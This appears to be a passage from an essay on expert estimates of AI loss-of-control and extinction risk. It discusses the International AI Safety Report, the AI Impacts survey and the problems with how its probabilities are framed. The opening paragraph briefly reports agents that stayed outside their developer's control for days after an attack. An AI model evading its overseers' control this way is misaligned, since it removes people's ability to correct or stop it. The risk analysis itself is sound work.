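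The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems couldn't yet cause this but were improving at some of the relevant skills, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was. The Hugging Face attack five months later showed that agents could stay out of their developer's control for days, although OpenAI did regain control.

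More than 100 experts contributed to that report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so it is a better guide to the range of opinion than any one group's warning. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work and those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected, but it doesn't recommend policies.

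In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

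The survey is large, but only about 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, and they did so before most of the developments this report describes. The answers also changed with the wording. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%. Another group answered a narrower question, about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI, and its median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the respondents can't have had very exact probabilities in mind.

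These percentages also don't show how likely people would be to win. Ignoring other causes of disaster, the chance of losing to AI is the chance of a conflict multiplied by the chance of losing it. Someone who thinks a conflict has a 5% chance of happening and would certainly end in defeat would answer 5%. Someone who thinks a conflict has a 50% chance of happening but that people would win nine times out of ten would give the same answer, despite disagreeing about whether the conflict is winnable. A better survey would ask for the two chances separately, first for an AI that needs human workers and then for one that doesn't.

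Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and that his team doubted whether such numbers were much use for policy. That doubt seems right, because weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while people forecasting a war with AI have no past cases to learn from. Most AI researchers also aren't experts on power grids, epidemics or military strategy.

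The experts' opinions still have some value, because they know how the systems work and how fast those systems are changing. When senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, sign the same warning as Hinton and Bengio, outsiders have good reason to take it seriously. But the experts' reasons are more useful than their percentages, because nobody can check whether 5% was the right number. Other people can check the reasons, for example by looking at whether robots are close to running a power station.
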